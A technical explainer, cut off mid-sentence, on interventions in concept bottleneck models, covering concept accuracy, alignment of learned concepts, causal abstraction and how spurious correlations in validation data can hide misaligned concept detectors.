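# Validating interventions on concept-based models: concept accuracy, spurious correlations and skewed validation data

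## What is a concept-based model, and what does it mean to intervene on it?

A concept-based model is a machine-learning model that predicts named properties of its input, called concepts, and derives its answer from those predictions. People choose the concepts beforehand, usually from the vocabulary of a field, such as wing colour and bill shape in birding or bone spurs and narrow joint spaces in radiology. An ordinary neural network goes straight from the pixels to a species or a diagnosis, so its user has no predicted concepts to check. The user of a concept-based model can find a wrong concept prediction, overwrite it and get a new answer.

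Overwriting a concept in this way is an intervention, and for many researchers it is the main reason to build such models. The usual evidence that interventions will work is the model's concept accuracy, roughly the share of concepts it predicts correctly on data it wasn't trained on. The quality of that evidence matters most in a field like medicine, where a doctor overwrites the concepts and the model's answer is a diagnosis.

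In 2009, Kumar and colleagues used this idea to recognise faces and Lampert and colleagues used it to identify animals, but end-to-end neural networks soon became more accurate than such models. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived the idea with modern networks and gave the two-part version its present name. A recent survey, *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), describes these models as ones that "factor predictions through intermediate, ideally human-understandable concepts". The word "ideally" is needed because nothing in the architecture guarantees that the number labelled "red wing" changes only with the redness of the wing, a property called alignment.

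### From photograph to answer

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) has two parts. The concept predictor $g$ takes an input $x$, such as the pixels of a photograph, and outputs $k$ numbers, one for each concept, $\hat c = g(x)$. The label predictor $f$ takes those $k$ numbers and outputs the predicted label, $\hat y = f(\hat c) = f(g(x))$. The model is called a "bottleneck" because $f$ receives information about the photograph only through the $k$ numbers.

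Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, built a small CBM that distinguishes Le Conte's sparrow from the Savannah sparrow using six concepts, including "striped chest", "white throat" and "crested head". Their label predictor $f$ is a logistic regression that adds up the weights of the concepts present and predicts one species if the total is positive and the other if it is negative. In their example of an intervention, the bird has a striped chest, but $g$ fails to detect the stripes and $f$ predicts the wrong species. The user sets "striped chest" to present, and $f$ then predicts the right species.

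Suppose (the numbers are invented) that "striped chest" carries a weight of +2 towards the right species and everything else adds up to −1. Marking the stripes as present raises the total from −1 to +1, which changes the answer from wrong to right. The intervention did not rerun or retrain $g$, so $g$ may well miss the stripes on the next similar bird.

In general, the user picks a set $S$ of concepts and supplies their values, while the rest keep the values the model predicted. In *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023) write the combined list as $\tilde c = \{\hat c_{\setminus S}, c_S\}$, and the new answer is $f(\tilde c)$.

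### Repairing an answer, or asking what it depends on

In the sparrow example, the user makes a correction, replacing a predicted value with the true one to repair the answer. Koh and colleagues give a medical example, in which a radiologist notices that the "bone spur" in the model's list is an artefact of the X-ray and deletes it. Anyone who knows the right diagnosis can check whether the correction worked.

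People also set concepts to values that are false of the image to find out what the answer depends on, such as whether the model would still grade a knee as severe if the joint space were not narrow. In *Concept Embedding Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022) give the example of a black bird with a black beak. Changing its size from medium to large, with every other concept unchanged, may change the answer from crow to raven. The image itself has not changed, so there is no true label for checking the new answer. Such a what-if intervention is informative only if "size" inside the model represents size. Deliberately false values can also help test whether a model bypasses its concepts. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) measures the response to both corrections and corruptions, on the reasoning that a model that bypasses its concepts should respond weakly to both.

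Both kinds of intervention change a value inside the model, not anything in the world. In an example from Koh and colleagues, swelling accompanies arthritis but does not cause it. Inducing swelling in a patient's knee would therefore not give the patient arthritis, but correcting a wrong predicted value for swelling can still improve the diagnosis. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) also counts a user's edits to the image itself as interventions, such as enhancing faint dots on a skin lesion until the model detects them. Here, "intervention" refers only to changes to concept values.

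### Three ways to train the two parts

Each training example needs an input, its concept labels and its task label. Koh and colleagues compared three ways to train on these examples.

In independent training, $g$ learns to predict the concept labels from the images and $f$ learns, separately, to predict the answer from the true concept labels. The parts meet only when the model goes into use. Sequential training fits $g$ in the same way, but then fits $f$ on the outputs of $g$, errors included. Joint training fits both at once by minimising

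$$\sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(f(g(x_i)),\, y_i\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_C\big(g_j(x_i),\, c_{ij}\big) \Big],$$

where $L_Y$ penalises wrong answers, $L_C$ penalises wrong concepts and $\lambda$ sets the exchange rate between them. With $\lambda$ near zero the concept labels hardly count and the result is an ordinary network. With a very large $\lambda$ it approaches sequential training.

The choice affects interventions because a correction feeds true values to $f$. Independent training uses only true values as input to $f$. Sequential and joint training use the outputs of $g$, which have a different distribution, so every correction moves the input of $f$ towards values that were not in its training data.

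### Hard values, soft values and vectors

For each concept, $g$ usually outputs a probability. In an example from *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025), an object gets 0.9 for "red". A model with soft values passes the 0.9 to $f$, while a model with hard values rounds it to 1 first. Soft values give better answers before anyone intervenes, partly because of leakage, in which the difference between 0.9 and 0.7 can carry information about the image beyond whether the object is red.

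Some models pass on the raw score from which a concept's probability is calculated. This score has no upper or lower limit, so it is not obvious what value a user should enter to mean "present". For their sequential and joint bird models, Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of that concept's scores in the training data for "present" and the 5th for "absent". They called this choice ad hoc. A joint model that used probabilities instead of raw scores responded better to corrections, but its task error before any correction was higher, at 22.4% compared with 19.9%.

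Hard values make corrections easy to define, but models that use them perform worse before any corrections are made. In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026), models with hard values started far below those with soft values and improved slowly over the first few corrections, which came in random order. Shin and colleagues also found that models with hard values started worse, but the gap closed much faster when the user corrected the most uncertain concepts first. Some of the disadvantage therefore comes from the order of the corrections.

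A concept embedding model (CEM), the design that Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues proposed, replaces the single number with a vector. For each concept $j$ the network computes two vectors from the image, $\hat c_j^{+}$ for the case that the concept is present and $\hat c_j^{-}$ for the case that it is absent, together with a probability $\hat p_j$, and hands $f$ the mixture

$$\hat c_j = \hat p_j\, \hat c_j^{+} + (1 - \hat p_j)\, \hat c_j^{-}.$$

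If $\hat p_j$ is 0.1 and the user knows that the concept is present, the user sets $\hat p_j$ to 1, and $f$ receives $\hat c_j^{+}$ instead of a blend that was nine-tenths $\hat c_j^{-}$. The training procedure makes such replacements at random to prepare $f$ for them.

Correcting "striped chest" in a hard-valued CBM inserts the same value, 1, for every photograph. In a CEM, the inserted vector comes from the photograph, so the same correction inserts different vectors for different photographs, and each can hold more information than the fact that the chest is striped. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues report that corrections improve a CEM's accuracy more than a standard CBM's, whereas *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* reports that the CEM gains less on bird photographs. These results need not conflict, because a model that starts from a higher accuracy has less left to gain.

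### Concept accuracy and the data behind it

For $n$ images and $k$ concepts, with each prediction rounded to 0 or 1,

$$\text{concept accuracy} = \frac{1}{nk} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat c_{ij} = c_{ij}\big].$$

The bracket counts 1 when the prediction for concept $j$ on image $i$ matches the label and 0 otherwise. Concept error is one minus concept accuracy, and task accuracy is the share of final answers that are correct. Because the formula averages over concepts, one badly predicted concept can have little effect on the result. With 112 concepts, a model could get "striped chest" wrong on every photograph and lose less than one percentage point of concept accuracy. Koh and colleagues therefore also plotted the accuracy of each concept separately.

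The images in the formula have to be ones the model was not trained on, because a model can score well on its training images by memorising them. Developers usually split their data into three sets. They fit the model's parameters on the training set, then choose among candidate models by their accuracy on the validation set. The chosen model's validation accuracy is partly due to luck, so they calculate the final figures on a test set that played no part in the choice.

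Koh and colleagues worked with knee X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, an American study of patients with or at risk of the disease, and with a public collection of 11,788 bird photographs. They split the knee patients at random into a training set of 2,456 people, a validation set of 421 and a test set of 1,295. The bird collection came with a test set, and they set aside a random fifth of the remaining photographs for validation. They used validation accuracy to choose the learning rate, when to stop training on the knees, and the order in which they later corrected the knee concepts. They also used it to choose $\lambda$, taking the joint model with the highest task accuracy among those that kept a high concept accuracy. Because the validation sets were chosen at random, features that occur together in the training images also occur together in the validation images.

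### What the 2020 paper measured

The bird task was to identify which of 200 species a bird belonged to, using 112 yes-or-no attributes. The researchers had given all birds of the same species the same attribute labels. The knee task was to grade arthritis from 0 to 3, using ten graded findings. Because a grade can be slightly or badly wrong, the knee figures are root mean square errors (RMSE), which give large errors more weight than small ones.

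| Model | Bird task error | Bird concept error | Knee task RMSE | Knee concept RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent CBM | 24.0% | 3.4% | 0.435 | 0.529 |
| Sequential CBM | 24.3% | 3.4% | 0.418 | 0.527 |
| Joint CBM | 19.9% | 3.1% | 0.418 | 0.543 |
| Ordinary network | 17.5% | none | 0.441 | none |

The bottleneck reduced accuracy somewhat on birds and not at all on knees, which went against the belief that interpretable models must predict worse. A concept error of 3.4% across 112 attributes means almost four wrong attributes per photograph on average.

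The researchers then used an oracle (a program with access to the true labels) to replace predicted concepts with true ones, and recomputed the answers. The gain is the task accuracy of $f(\tilde c)$ minus that of $f(\hat c)$. In the knee task, correcting two findings out of ten lowered the RMSE from above 0.4 to about 0.3. In the bird task, the oracle corrected whole groups of attributes, such as everything about wing colour, and accuracy didn't rise much until several groups had been corrected. Shin and colleagues later found that correcting 11 of the 28 groups, taken in random order, halved the task error on the birds, and that correcting every concept eliminated it.

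People correct concepts less thoroughly than an oracle does. When Bogani and colleagues let participants change the concepts in their sparrow model, 35% never did. Across all participants, people changed a concept 33% of the time when its value was wrong and 5% of the time when it was right. They classified 88% of the birds correctly when they had intervened and 79% when they had not, but part of this difference may be because they chose when to intervene.

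Koh and colleagues also found two cases in which correcting concepts worked less well. A jointly trained knee model with $\lambda$ lowered to 0.01 got slightly worse when the oracle corrected it, which was to be expected because its concepts matched the true ones less closely. Replacing the three-layer label predictor with a single linear layer also made corrections less effective, and the researchers could not explain why. In independent and sequential training, the choice of $f$ does not affect $g$, so concept accuracy was the same with either label predictor, yet the benefit of correcting the concepts differed. They concluded that "task and concept accuracies alone are insufficient" for telling how well corrections will work.

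Later work mostly built on the encouraging results. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues summarised the promise of a CBM as three properties: a user can see which concepts matter, the concepts suffice to predict the answer, and replacing predicted concepts with true ones improves the prediction. They doubted that joint training delivers any of the three. The bird photographs still became the standard test, and Skirzyński and colleagues found them in 72 of 123 papers on CBMs since 2020.

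The practice of citing concept accuracy in support of interventions goes back to the 2020 paper. Koh and colleagues argue in its introduction that interventions are valid to the extent that predicted concepts align with true ones, and that concept accuracy on a held-out validation set estimates this alignment. They note that a model with perfect concept accuracy on all possible inputs would be aligned, but they add in a footnote that a validation set might be skewed, in which case "models that learn spurious correlations can still achieve high concept accuracy". No held-out set contains all possible inputs, and theirs contained different patients and photographs from the training sets but came from the same two collections. Does a concept error of 3% on such a set support the claim that a user who sets "striped chest" by hand changes only the model's value for the stripes?

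## What makes an intervention on a learned concept valid?

Someone who overwrites a model's value for "striped chest" assumes that the model predicts the concept with low error, that the value represents stripes and nothing else, and that replacing it with the true value improves the model's answer. Each assumption needs its own evidence.

### Three claims and the evidence for each

For accuracy, a labelled sample of the inputs that the model will meet in use is enough.

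Shared meaning, or alignment, is a claim about how the concept value would change if the input were different, so supporting it requires changing inputs and observing the value. Removing the stripes from a photograph should lower the value for "striped chest", while changing only the head, background and lighting should leave it unchanged.

The claim that corrections help concerns the whole model, including the label predictor $f$. Its evidence is the gain in task accuracy from corrections.

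Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, similarly separates task accuracy, concept accuracy and "intervenability", which is whether the model, given the true concepts, answers as an expert would. He does not list shared meaning as a separate criterion, because he uses intervenability to test whether the model uses its concepts correctly. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, treat shared meaning separately. They ask whether a concept's value depends on the evidence a person would inspect, call this a precondition of useful interventions, and test it without correcting any concepts.

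Their example is a model that predicts "curved beak" from features of the whole bird that reveal its species. The predictions can be accurate, because birds of that species usually have curved beaks. During training, $f$ learns to use the predicted value as evidence about the species. A person then inspects the beak and corrects the value. The new value describes the beak itself, but $f$ still treats it as evidence about the species, so the change in the answer no longer reflects the person's judgement.

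There are other cases where one of these claims is true and another is false. A detector that responds only to stripes, but very noisily, is aligned but inaccurate. Espinosa Zarlenga also points to hybrid CBMs, which place extra unnamed numbers beside the concepts. Such a model can keep its concept predictions separate from the extra information, but after ordinary joint training it does not respond well to corrections, because nothing in that training forces $f$ to rely on the named values.

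### Turning knobs and watching the concepts

*Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) gives the most detailed account of shared meaning. It starts with a person and a model that each describe the same image using a set of concepts. The two can communicate if concepts with the same name have the same meaning, and according to the paper, concept accuracy is not enough to establish this.

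An image results from factors $G = (G_1, \dots, G_n)$, such as a bird's plumage and pose, the light and the background. The model turns the image into concept values $M = (M_1, \dots, M_k)$. Between the two lies a map from factors to machine concepts,

$$p(M \mid G) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p(X \mid G)}\big[\,p(M \mid x)\,\big],$$

which averages over all the images that the same factors could have produced. In the simplest case, the person's concepts are themselves some of the factors. In general the person has a separate vocabulary $H$, and the same definitions apply to the map from $H$ to $M$. That vocabulary belongs to a particular person. A doctor may need the word "intraepithelial" where a patient can do nothing with it, and the people who labelled a public dataset may have used a familiar name in a sense that the eventual user does not share.

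Marconato and colleagues explain when a human concept's name also fits a machine concept by imagining a person with a set of knobs, one for each factor the person understands, and a display of the machine's concept values. If turning the knob for stripes changes one value in a way the person can anticipate, the person can name that value "striped chest". With six yes-or-no concepts, as in the sparrow model, six turns would be enough to name them all. If the model instead stored the same information in a scrambled code, the person might need up to $2^6 = 64$ examples to work it out.

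Turning a knob corresponds to Judea Pearl's do-operator. The expression $do(G_i \leftarrow g_i)$ means forcing the factor $G_i$ to the value $g_i$, which cuts it off from whatever normally determines it. Forcing a bird's chest to be striped leaves its head, wings and habitat unchanged, whereas selecting photographs of birds with striped chests also changes which heads, wings and habitats appear, because stripes go with certain species. Two factors can therefore be strongly correlated in a dataset and still have separate knobs, provided that the correlation comes from a common cause and not from one factor acting on the other.

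With this notation, a machine representation is aligned if each named value can be written as

$$M_j = \mu_j\big(G_{\pi(j)},\, N_j\big),$$

where $\pi(j)$ picks out the one factor that $M_j$ stands for, $N_j$ is independent noise and $\mu_j$ is the function that links them. Two conditions apply:

- **D1:** as long as $G_{\pi(j)}$ stays fixed, $M_j$ does not change, even when someone forcibly changes the other factors.
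- **D2:** as $G_{\pi(j)}$ increases, the average of $M_j$ over the noise always rises or always falls.

The "other factors" in D1 include factors with no corresponding concept. Marconato and colleagues illustrate this with images of a white shape on a black background. A concept predictor learns shape and size from full labels, on images where the shape is always in the centre. The researcher then freezes the predictor and moves the shape around. If a new classifier can use the "shape" and "size" values to predict whether the shape is nearer the top right or the bottom left, those values also encode position and violate D1. Concept accuracy on ordinary held-out images cannot establish D1, because those images show the factors only in their usual combinations.

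D2 is a weak condition for a yes-or-no concept because it requires only that the average value differ between "present" and "absent", in either direction and by any amount. An average that rises from 0.50 to 0.51 when stripes appear would satisfy it, so even perfect alignment does not imply accuracy. D2 matters more for graded concepts, such as the knee findings that Koh and colleagues used.

### Why disentanglement is not enough

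Researchers who want interpretable representations have often aimed for disentanglement, in which each machine value carries information about at most one factor. In the causal version of the definition, every $M_j$ has some factor $G_i$ for which

$$p\big(M_j \mid do(G_i \leftarrow g_i)\big) = p\big(M_j \mid do(G_i \leftarrow g_i,\; G_{-i} \leftarrow g_{-i})\big)$$

whatever values $g_{-i}$ someone forces on all the remaining factors. Fixing $G_i$ insulates $M_j$ from everything else. Marconato and colleagues prove that, with independent noise, this is equivalent to D1.

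The equation restricts which factor $M_j$ depends on, but not how it depends on that factor. Suppose a model represents the size of a bird as 0.5 for small, 0.9 for medium and 0.1 for large. The value depends only on size, so the representation is disentangled. But a user who enters a high number such as 0.9 to mean "large" has actually entered the value for "medium". The model could also give small and large birds the same number, and then no value the user enters could distinguish them. D2 rules out both cases.

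Someone could repair the first code by working out which number means which size, but not the second. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) makes the same distinction for models that learn to add handwritten digits without labels for the individual digits. A user can rename the learned digits if the model has shuffled them, but not if it has merged two digits into one.

### Concepts that come in blocks

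Some human concepts do not correspond to a single number. A model may store an object's main colour as a row of yes-or-no values, one for each colour. It may store a position as an angle and a distance, while a person thinks of it as left-right and up-down. Changing the left-right position then changes both the angle and the distance, and so does changing the up-down position. This violates D1, although the person can still understand the representation.

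For such cases, Marconato and colleagues define block-wise alignment. They divide the human concepts and the machine concepts into blocks and require each machine block to depend on only one human block, though a machine concept may depend on several human concepts within that block. They replace D2 with the requirement that the average mapping within each block be invertible, so that it loses no distinctions, and simple enough for the person to anticipate.

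Whether people can anticipate a mapping is partly a psychological question that user studies would have to answer. People should have little trouble with a mapping that rotates and rescales a pair of coordinates. Conformal maps, which preserve angles but can bend straight lines, may be too hard for most people to anticipate, even when they are invertible. The contents of a block also matter. If "nose shape" and "sky colour" are in the same block, changing the nose might alter the representation of the sky.

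A user who intervenes should therefore set a block as a whole. Changing an object's main colour to blue means setting "blue" to present and the old colour to absent, because changing only one of them would describe an impossible object. Koh and colleagues' oracle similarly corrected all the attributes of a bird's wing colour together.

### Heating a piece of metal

So far, the person has changed things in the world and observed how the machine's values change. An intervention on a concept-based model changes one of the machine's values directly. Alignment alone does not guarantee that the two operations have the same effect.

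Marconato and colleagues show this with a piece of metal whose temperature affects its colour. Suppose the model has one value aligned with temperature and another with colour. Heating the metal changes both values, because the metal in the new image is hotter and has a different colour. Painting the metal changes only the colour value. Each value changes only when the property it is named after changes.

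Now a user sets the temperature value to "hot" inside the model without heating the metal. The user believes heat changes the colour, but the model has no arrow from temperature to colour, so the colour value stays the same. To show the effect on an answer, suppose we add an invented label predictor to the example. It adds 1 if the bar is hot and 1 if it glows, then subtracts 1.5, and classifies the bar as ready for forging if the total is positive.

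| | Hot | Glowing | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold bar, before any change | 0 | 0 | −1.5 | Not ready |
| Heat the bar, then read off the concepts | 1 | 1 | +0.5 | Ready |
| Set "hot" inside the model | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | Not ready |

The two ways of making the bar hot lead to different answers, although both concepts are aligned. The missing property is causal abstraction, a consistency condition between two causal models, here the person's and the machine's. If $\beta$ translates human concepts into machine concepts and $\beta_*$ applies the same translation to a whole distribution, the condition is

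$$\beta_*\Big[p\big(H \mid do(H_{\mathcal I} \leftarrow h_{\mathcal I})\big)\Big] = p\big(M \mid do(M_{\mathcal J} \leftarrow m_{\mathcal J})\big)$$

for every intervention on human concepts and its machine counterpart. On the left, the person intervenes, works out the consequences and then translates them. On the right, the person translates the intervention first and lets the machine work out the consequences. For the metal bar, the left side gives "hot and glowing" and the right side gives "hot and not glowing".

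Ordinary CBMs are built like the machine in this example. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (2026) describes them as "flat" bottlenecks, in which every concept feeds directly into the output. Overwriting one concept leaves the others at their predicted values, even if the concepts are causally linked in the world.

The effect of a missing arrow between concepts depends on whether the user is correcting a prediction or asking a what-if question. Suppose a photograph shows a hot, glowing bar and the model has missed only the heat. Setting "hot" to its true value then makes both concepts correct, and the missing arrow does no harm because the glow is already in the image. If the user instead asks what would happen if a cold bar were hot, the model leaves out the part of the effect that runs through the glow. The user can include it by also setting "glowing", but only if they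 know that heat makes metal glow.

Researchers usually measure causal abstraction by degree. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) explains that they sample many interventions and measure how often the model and its abstract description agree. Even high agreement can mislead if the researcher is free to choose the translation between the two. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a language model that matches singular subjects with "is" and plural ones with "are". They add a neuron that records whether the subject is masculine or feminine but has no outgoing connections, so it cannot influence the output. A translation that mixes this neuron with the model's internal direction for singular and plural can make gender appear to control the verb. Swapping "man" for "woman" through this translation changes "is" to "are", though the original model never uses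 gender to choose the verb.

In experiments on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, Sutter and colleagues found such spurious features in trained models even when they allowed only linear translations. This error is less likely in a CBM, because its designer decides before training which number is called "striped chest". The risk is greater when a researcher searches a trained network for a translation that passes the test.

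### Would helpful corrections be enough?

A user could reply that shared meaning isn't essential. A radiologist who deletes a falsely predicted bone spur wants the right diagnosis, and if the deletion reliably produces it, it may not matter what else the concept's value encodes.

An experiment by Espinosa Zarlenga supports this view. It used an otherwise ordinary network for bird photographs and assigned 22 of its neurons to 22 concepts. The training loss included an extra penalty for wrong answers after these neurons were set to the true concept values, but no term that rewarded them for predicting the concepts. The trained network's task accuracy rose as the experimenter set more of the neurons to their true values.

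Yet the neurons also came to resemble the concepts. In pairs of photographs where only one contained a concept, the neuron assigned to that concept had a higher value for the photograph containing it about 81% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For a CBM that learned the same 22 concepts from labels, the figure was about 94%. Training for useful corrections therefore produced some of the correspondence that the objection treats as unnecessary. But these percentages are observational, and a neuron could reach them by responding to something that merely accompanies its concept.

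*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports a more direct test of whether concept names matter. The researchers edited the values of the concepts that each image's labels marked as present, which raised accuracy on bird photographs from 76.5% to 83.2%. They then shuffled the labels, so that the edits changed the same number of values per image, but the wrong ones, and accuracy fell to 53.5%. On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday images, true labels raised accuracy from 81.7% to 87.1%, and shuffled labels left it at 81.1%. The benefit therefore depends on matching each concept name to the right value. But shuffling is a coarse test. A "curved beak" value that actually tracks species could pass it, because beak shape and species agree on most birds.

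A model can also get every answer right and yet give a wrong answer after every correction. In an example from Barbiero and colleagues, a model decides whether a digit is even. When shown a zero, it activates the concept named "one" and correctly answers "even", because $f$ has learned the same swapped meanings. A user who corrects "one" to "zero" would change the answer to "odd". Concept accuracy would reveal a complete swap immediately, but not a mismatch that appears only on rare inputs.

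In a later paper, *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) therefore make shared meaning a requirement separate from the user's ability to predict the model's output. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) objects that their framework doesn't make clear how violating such requirements leads to concrete failures. For corrections, the swapped digits and the curved beak show at least two ways this can happen.

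Helpfulness is also measured as an average over a test set, while a user corrects one case at a time. In the bird experiment with true labels, the edits changed 9.9% of the answers that had been right, and Skirzyński and colleagues found that corrections can even lower overall accuracy when the concept set is machine-made. In *Concept Labels Are Not Enough*, a model that gained more than a CEM from true concept values also lost more from false ones. If a concept's name means one thing to the user but the model learned something else, a value that is true in the user's sense can act as a false one in the model. The objection fails outright for what-if questions, which have no true answer to check.

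The objection would be stronger if Marconato and colleagues demanded perfect alignment, but they do not. People communicate well enough without agreeing exactly on what words mean, so approximate alignment can suffice, and how close it must be depends on the application. Alignment can also be local, holding for some concepts and not others. A model that sorts apples into ripe and unripe needs a reliable meaning for "red" but perhaps not for "blue", if blue never appears in its explanations. Even perfect alignment does not guarantee success, since an inattentive or overloaded user can still misread a concept.

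Local alignment helps only if it covers the inputs on which people intervene, and those inputs are not a random sample. In the sparrow study by Bogani and colleagues, participants changed wrong concept values far more often than right ones. A model that infers a curved beak from the species will tend to be wrong about birds whose beaks are hidden or unusual for their species. The species cues don't match the beak on those birds, so people make corrections where alignment is weakest.

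## How can a misaligned concept score well on held-out data?

Suppose a model predicts "red wing" from a forest background because most of the red-winged birds in its training photographs are in forests. The background is a proxy, a feature the model uses to predict the concept because the two occur together in the data. The mistake can only be detected in conflict cases, which are photographs of red wings without a forest or of a forest without red wings. If the held-out set contains few of them, the model can get every one wrong and still have high concept accuracy.

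### Concept accuracy as a weighted average

Take one yes-or-no concept $c$ and one yes-or-no proxy $s$. Together they sort the images into four cells. Let $q(c,s)$ be the share of held-out images in a cell, and $a(c,s)$ the share of that cell's images on which the model predicts the concept correctly. The accuracy for this concept is

$$A = \sum_{c,s} q(c,s)\, a(c,s).$$

The values of $a$ depend on the model, but the values of $q$ depend on how the images were collected. A random split gives the training, validation and test sets the same $q$, apart from chance differences, so the held-out images contain the same misleading correlation that the model learned in training. Collecting more images in the same way does not help, because they have the same $q$ too.

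Researchers who study ordinary classifiers call these cells groups. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) uses the Waterbirds dataset, in which waterbirds and landbirds appear on water or land backgrounds that usually match the bird. Of its 4,795 training images, only 56 show a waterbird on land. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes any dataset as a mixture of such groups, whose proportions can change between training and use. In seven of the ten datasets for which it gives group sizes, the smallest group made up at most 1.2% of the training images.

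### Red wings in the forest

In a hypothetical example, a validation set has 1,000 photographs, and the bird has a red wing in half of them. The background is forest in 95% of the photographs with a red wing and in 5% of those without one, which leaves 50 conflict cases.

A developer has two candidate detectors for "red wing". The background detector ignores the bird and outputs "present" whenever it detects a forest. The wing detector uses only the wing but is noisy, so it classifies 90% of the images in each cell correctly.

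| | Images | Background detector | Wing detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red wing, forest | 475 | 100% | 90% |
| No red wing, no forest | 475 | 100% | 90% |
| Red wing, no forest | 25 | 0% | 90% |
| No red wing, forest | 25 | 0% | 90% |
| All 1,000 images | 1,000 | 95% | 90% |
| Four cells weighted equally | | 50% | 90% |

A developer who keeps the candidate with the higher validation accuracy keeps the background detector. The gap of five percentage points is more than four times its standard error, so this is not bad luck. A larger validation set with the same $q$ would make the wrong choice more certain. With these two candidates, the developer picks the wrong one whenever the background agrees with the concept more often than the wing detector does.

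Combining the two kinds of evidence doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose a model uses both as well as the data allow. The background is misleading on 5% of images and the appearance of the wing on 10%, so when they point to different answers, the odds favour the background by 19 to 9. The model gives a bird outside the forest a probability of about 32% for "red wing" if its wing looks red, and about 0.6% if it doesn't. The wing therefore affects the soft value, but the rounded prediction follows the background on every image. No predictor with only these two pieces of evidence can score higher on this set, yet this one gets all 50 conflict cases wrong.

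Correlated evidence can make concept predictions more accurate, so a background detector is the better tool for someone who only wants to tag more photographs from the same collection. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2024) rejects this accuracy as a defence of using correlated evidence, arguing that if a model predicts "Red Fruit" from the presence of a fruit bowl, the prediction can no longer explain an answer in terms of red fruit. The defence also fails for interventions, because the person who overwrites "red wing" has looked at the wing, not at the trees in the background.

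### Rare concepts and rare conditions

Yang and colleagues distinguish four kinds of skew: a correlation with a proxy, a rare class, a rare attribute, and an attribute that never occurs in training. For a concept predictor, the class is the concept's value and the attribute is any other property of the image.

If only 4% of the birds in a set have red wings, a detector that always outputs "absent" has an accuracy of 96% without using the image at all. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the accuracy on images with the concept and the accuracy on images without it:

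$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \tfrac12\big(\text{accuracy when } c=1\big) + \tfrac12\big(\text{accuracy when } c=0\big).$$

A detector that always outputs "absent" scores 0% on images with the concept and 100% on images without it, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as a coin toss. This matters because images with a concept are often rarer than images without it, which is why *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) weights each concept's training loss by its class imbalance. *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez, 2026) uses balanced accuracy on a validation set as each concept's reliability score, then trains the label predictor to depend less on concepts with low scores.

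Balanced accuracy does not expose the background detector, however. In the forest example, the detector is right on 95% of the red wings and 95% of the other wings, so its balanced accuracy is also 95%. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) found the same weakness in trained concept detectors. They used test sets with equal numbers of images with and without each concept, and accuracy fell from 83% to 55% when random backgrounds replaced the originals.

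A related criterion is worst-class accuracy, the lower of the two accuracies that balanced accuracy averages. Yang and colleagues found that choosing models by it worked surprisingly well, even without group labels in the validation set. In the forest example, the background detector would still win, by 95% to 90%. Worst-class accuracy can detect a proxy only if the proxy fails more often for one value of the concept than for the other, and here it fails equally often for both.

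A concept detector can fail on photographs with a rare attribute and still score well, even if the attribute is uncorrelated with the concept. Suppose 2% of the photographs were taken at dusk, and a red-wing detector is perfect in daylight but guesses at dusk. Its accuracy is 99%, and its balanced accuracy is also 99% if red wings are equally common at both times of day. For a user who photographs birds only at dusk, the detector would be no better than chance.

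Plotting each concept's accuracy separately, as Koh and colleagues did, reveals a badly predicted concept that an average over 112 concepts would hide. But a concept that follows a proxy can still look accurate in such a plot, as the background detector would with its 95% accuracy.

### Cells without any images

In an example from Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez, "wings" always appear against a blue background. The concept and the proxy then have a correlation of 1, and both conflict cells are empty. Because $q(c,s)=0$ for those cells, the measured accuracy doesn't depend on how the model would classify such images. A detector of blue backgrounds would score 100%, as would a perfect detector of wings, and no statistic calculated from these images could distinguish the two.

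Empty cells are common in some real datasets. In *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher defined 43 concepts for a collection of German traffic signs, which gives 903 pairs. They wanted to compare accuracy on test images where both concepts of a pair were present or both absent with accuracy on images where only one was present. This required at least one image in each of the four cells, which only 18 pairs had.

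An empty cell does not always matter. A bird cannot be both small and medium-sized, so that cell will stay empty in use. But a red-winged bird can leave the forest, so an empty cell for red-winged birds outside the forest reflects where the photographers went. In Marconato and colleagues' terms, wing colour and background can be varied independently, even though the sampling has correlated them. Impossible and unsampled combinations look the same in the data, so someone who knows the subject has to decide which ones could occur in use.

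The decision also depends on what the user wants to do with the model. In the traffic-sign data, the octagonal shape and the word "stop" occur only on the stop sign, so a model that confuses them will rarely make a visible mistake on a German road. But the data has no examples to test how the model would respond to an octagonal sign without the word, which matters if the user wants to ask about one.

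### What a low overall error rules out

When a cell does contain images, the overall error limits how bad the model can be in it. Write $e(c,s) = 1 - a(c,s)$ for the error in one cell and $E = 1 - A$ for the overall error. Since $E$ is a sum of terms that cannot be negative, it is at least as large as any one of them, so $E \ge q(c,s)\,e(c,s)$ and

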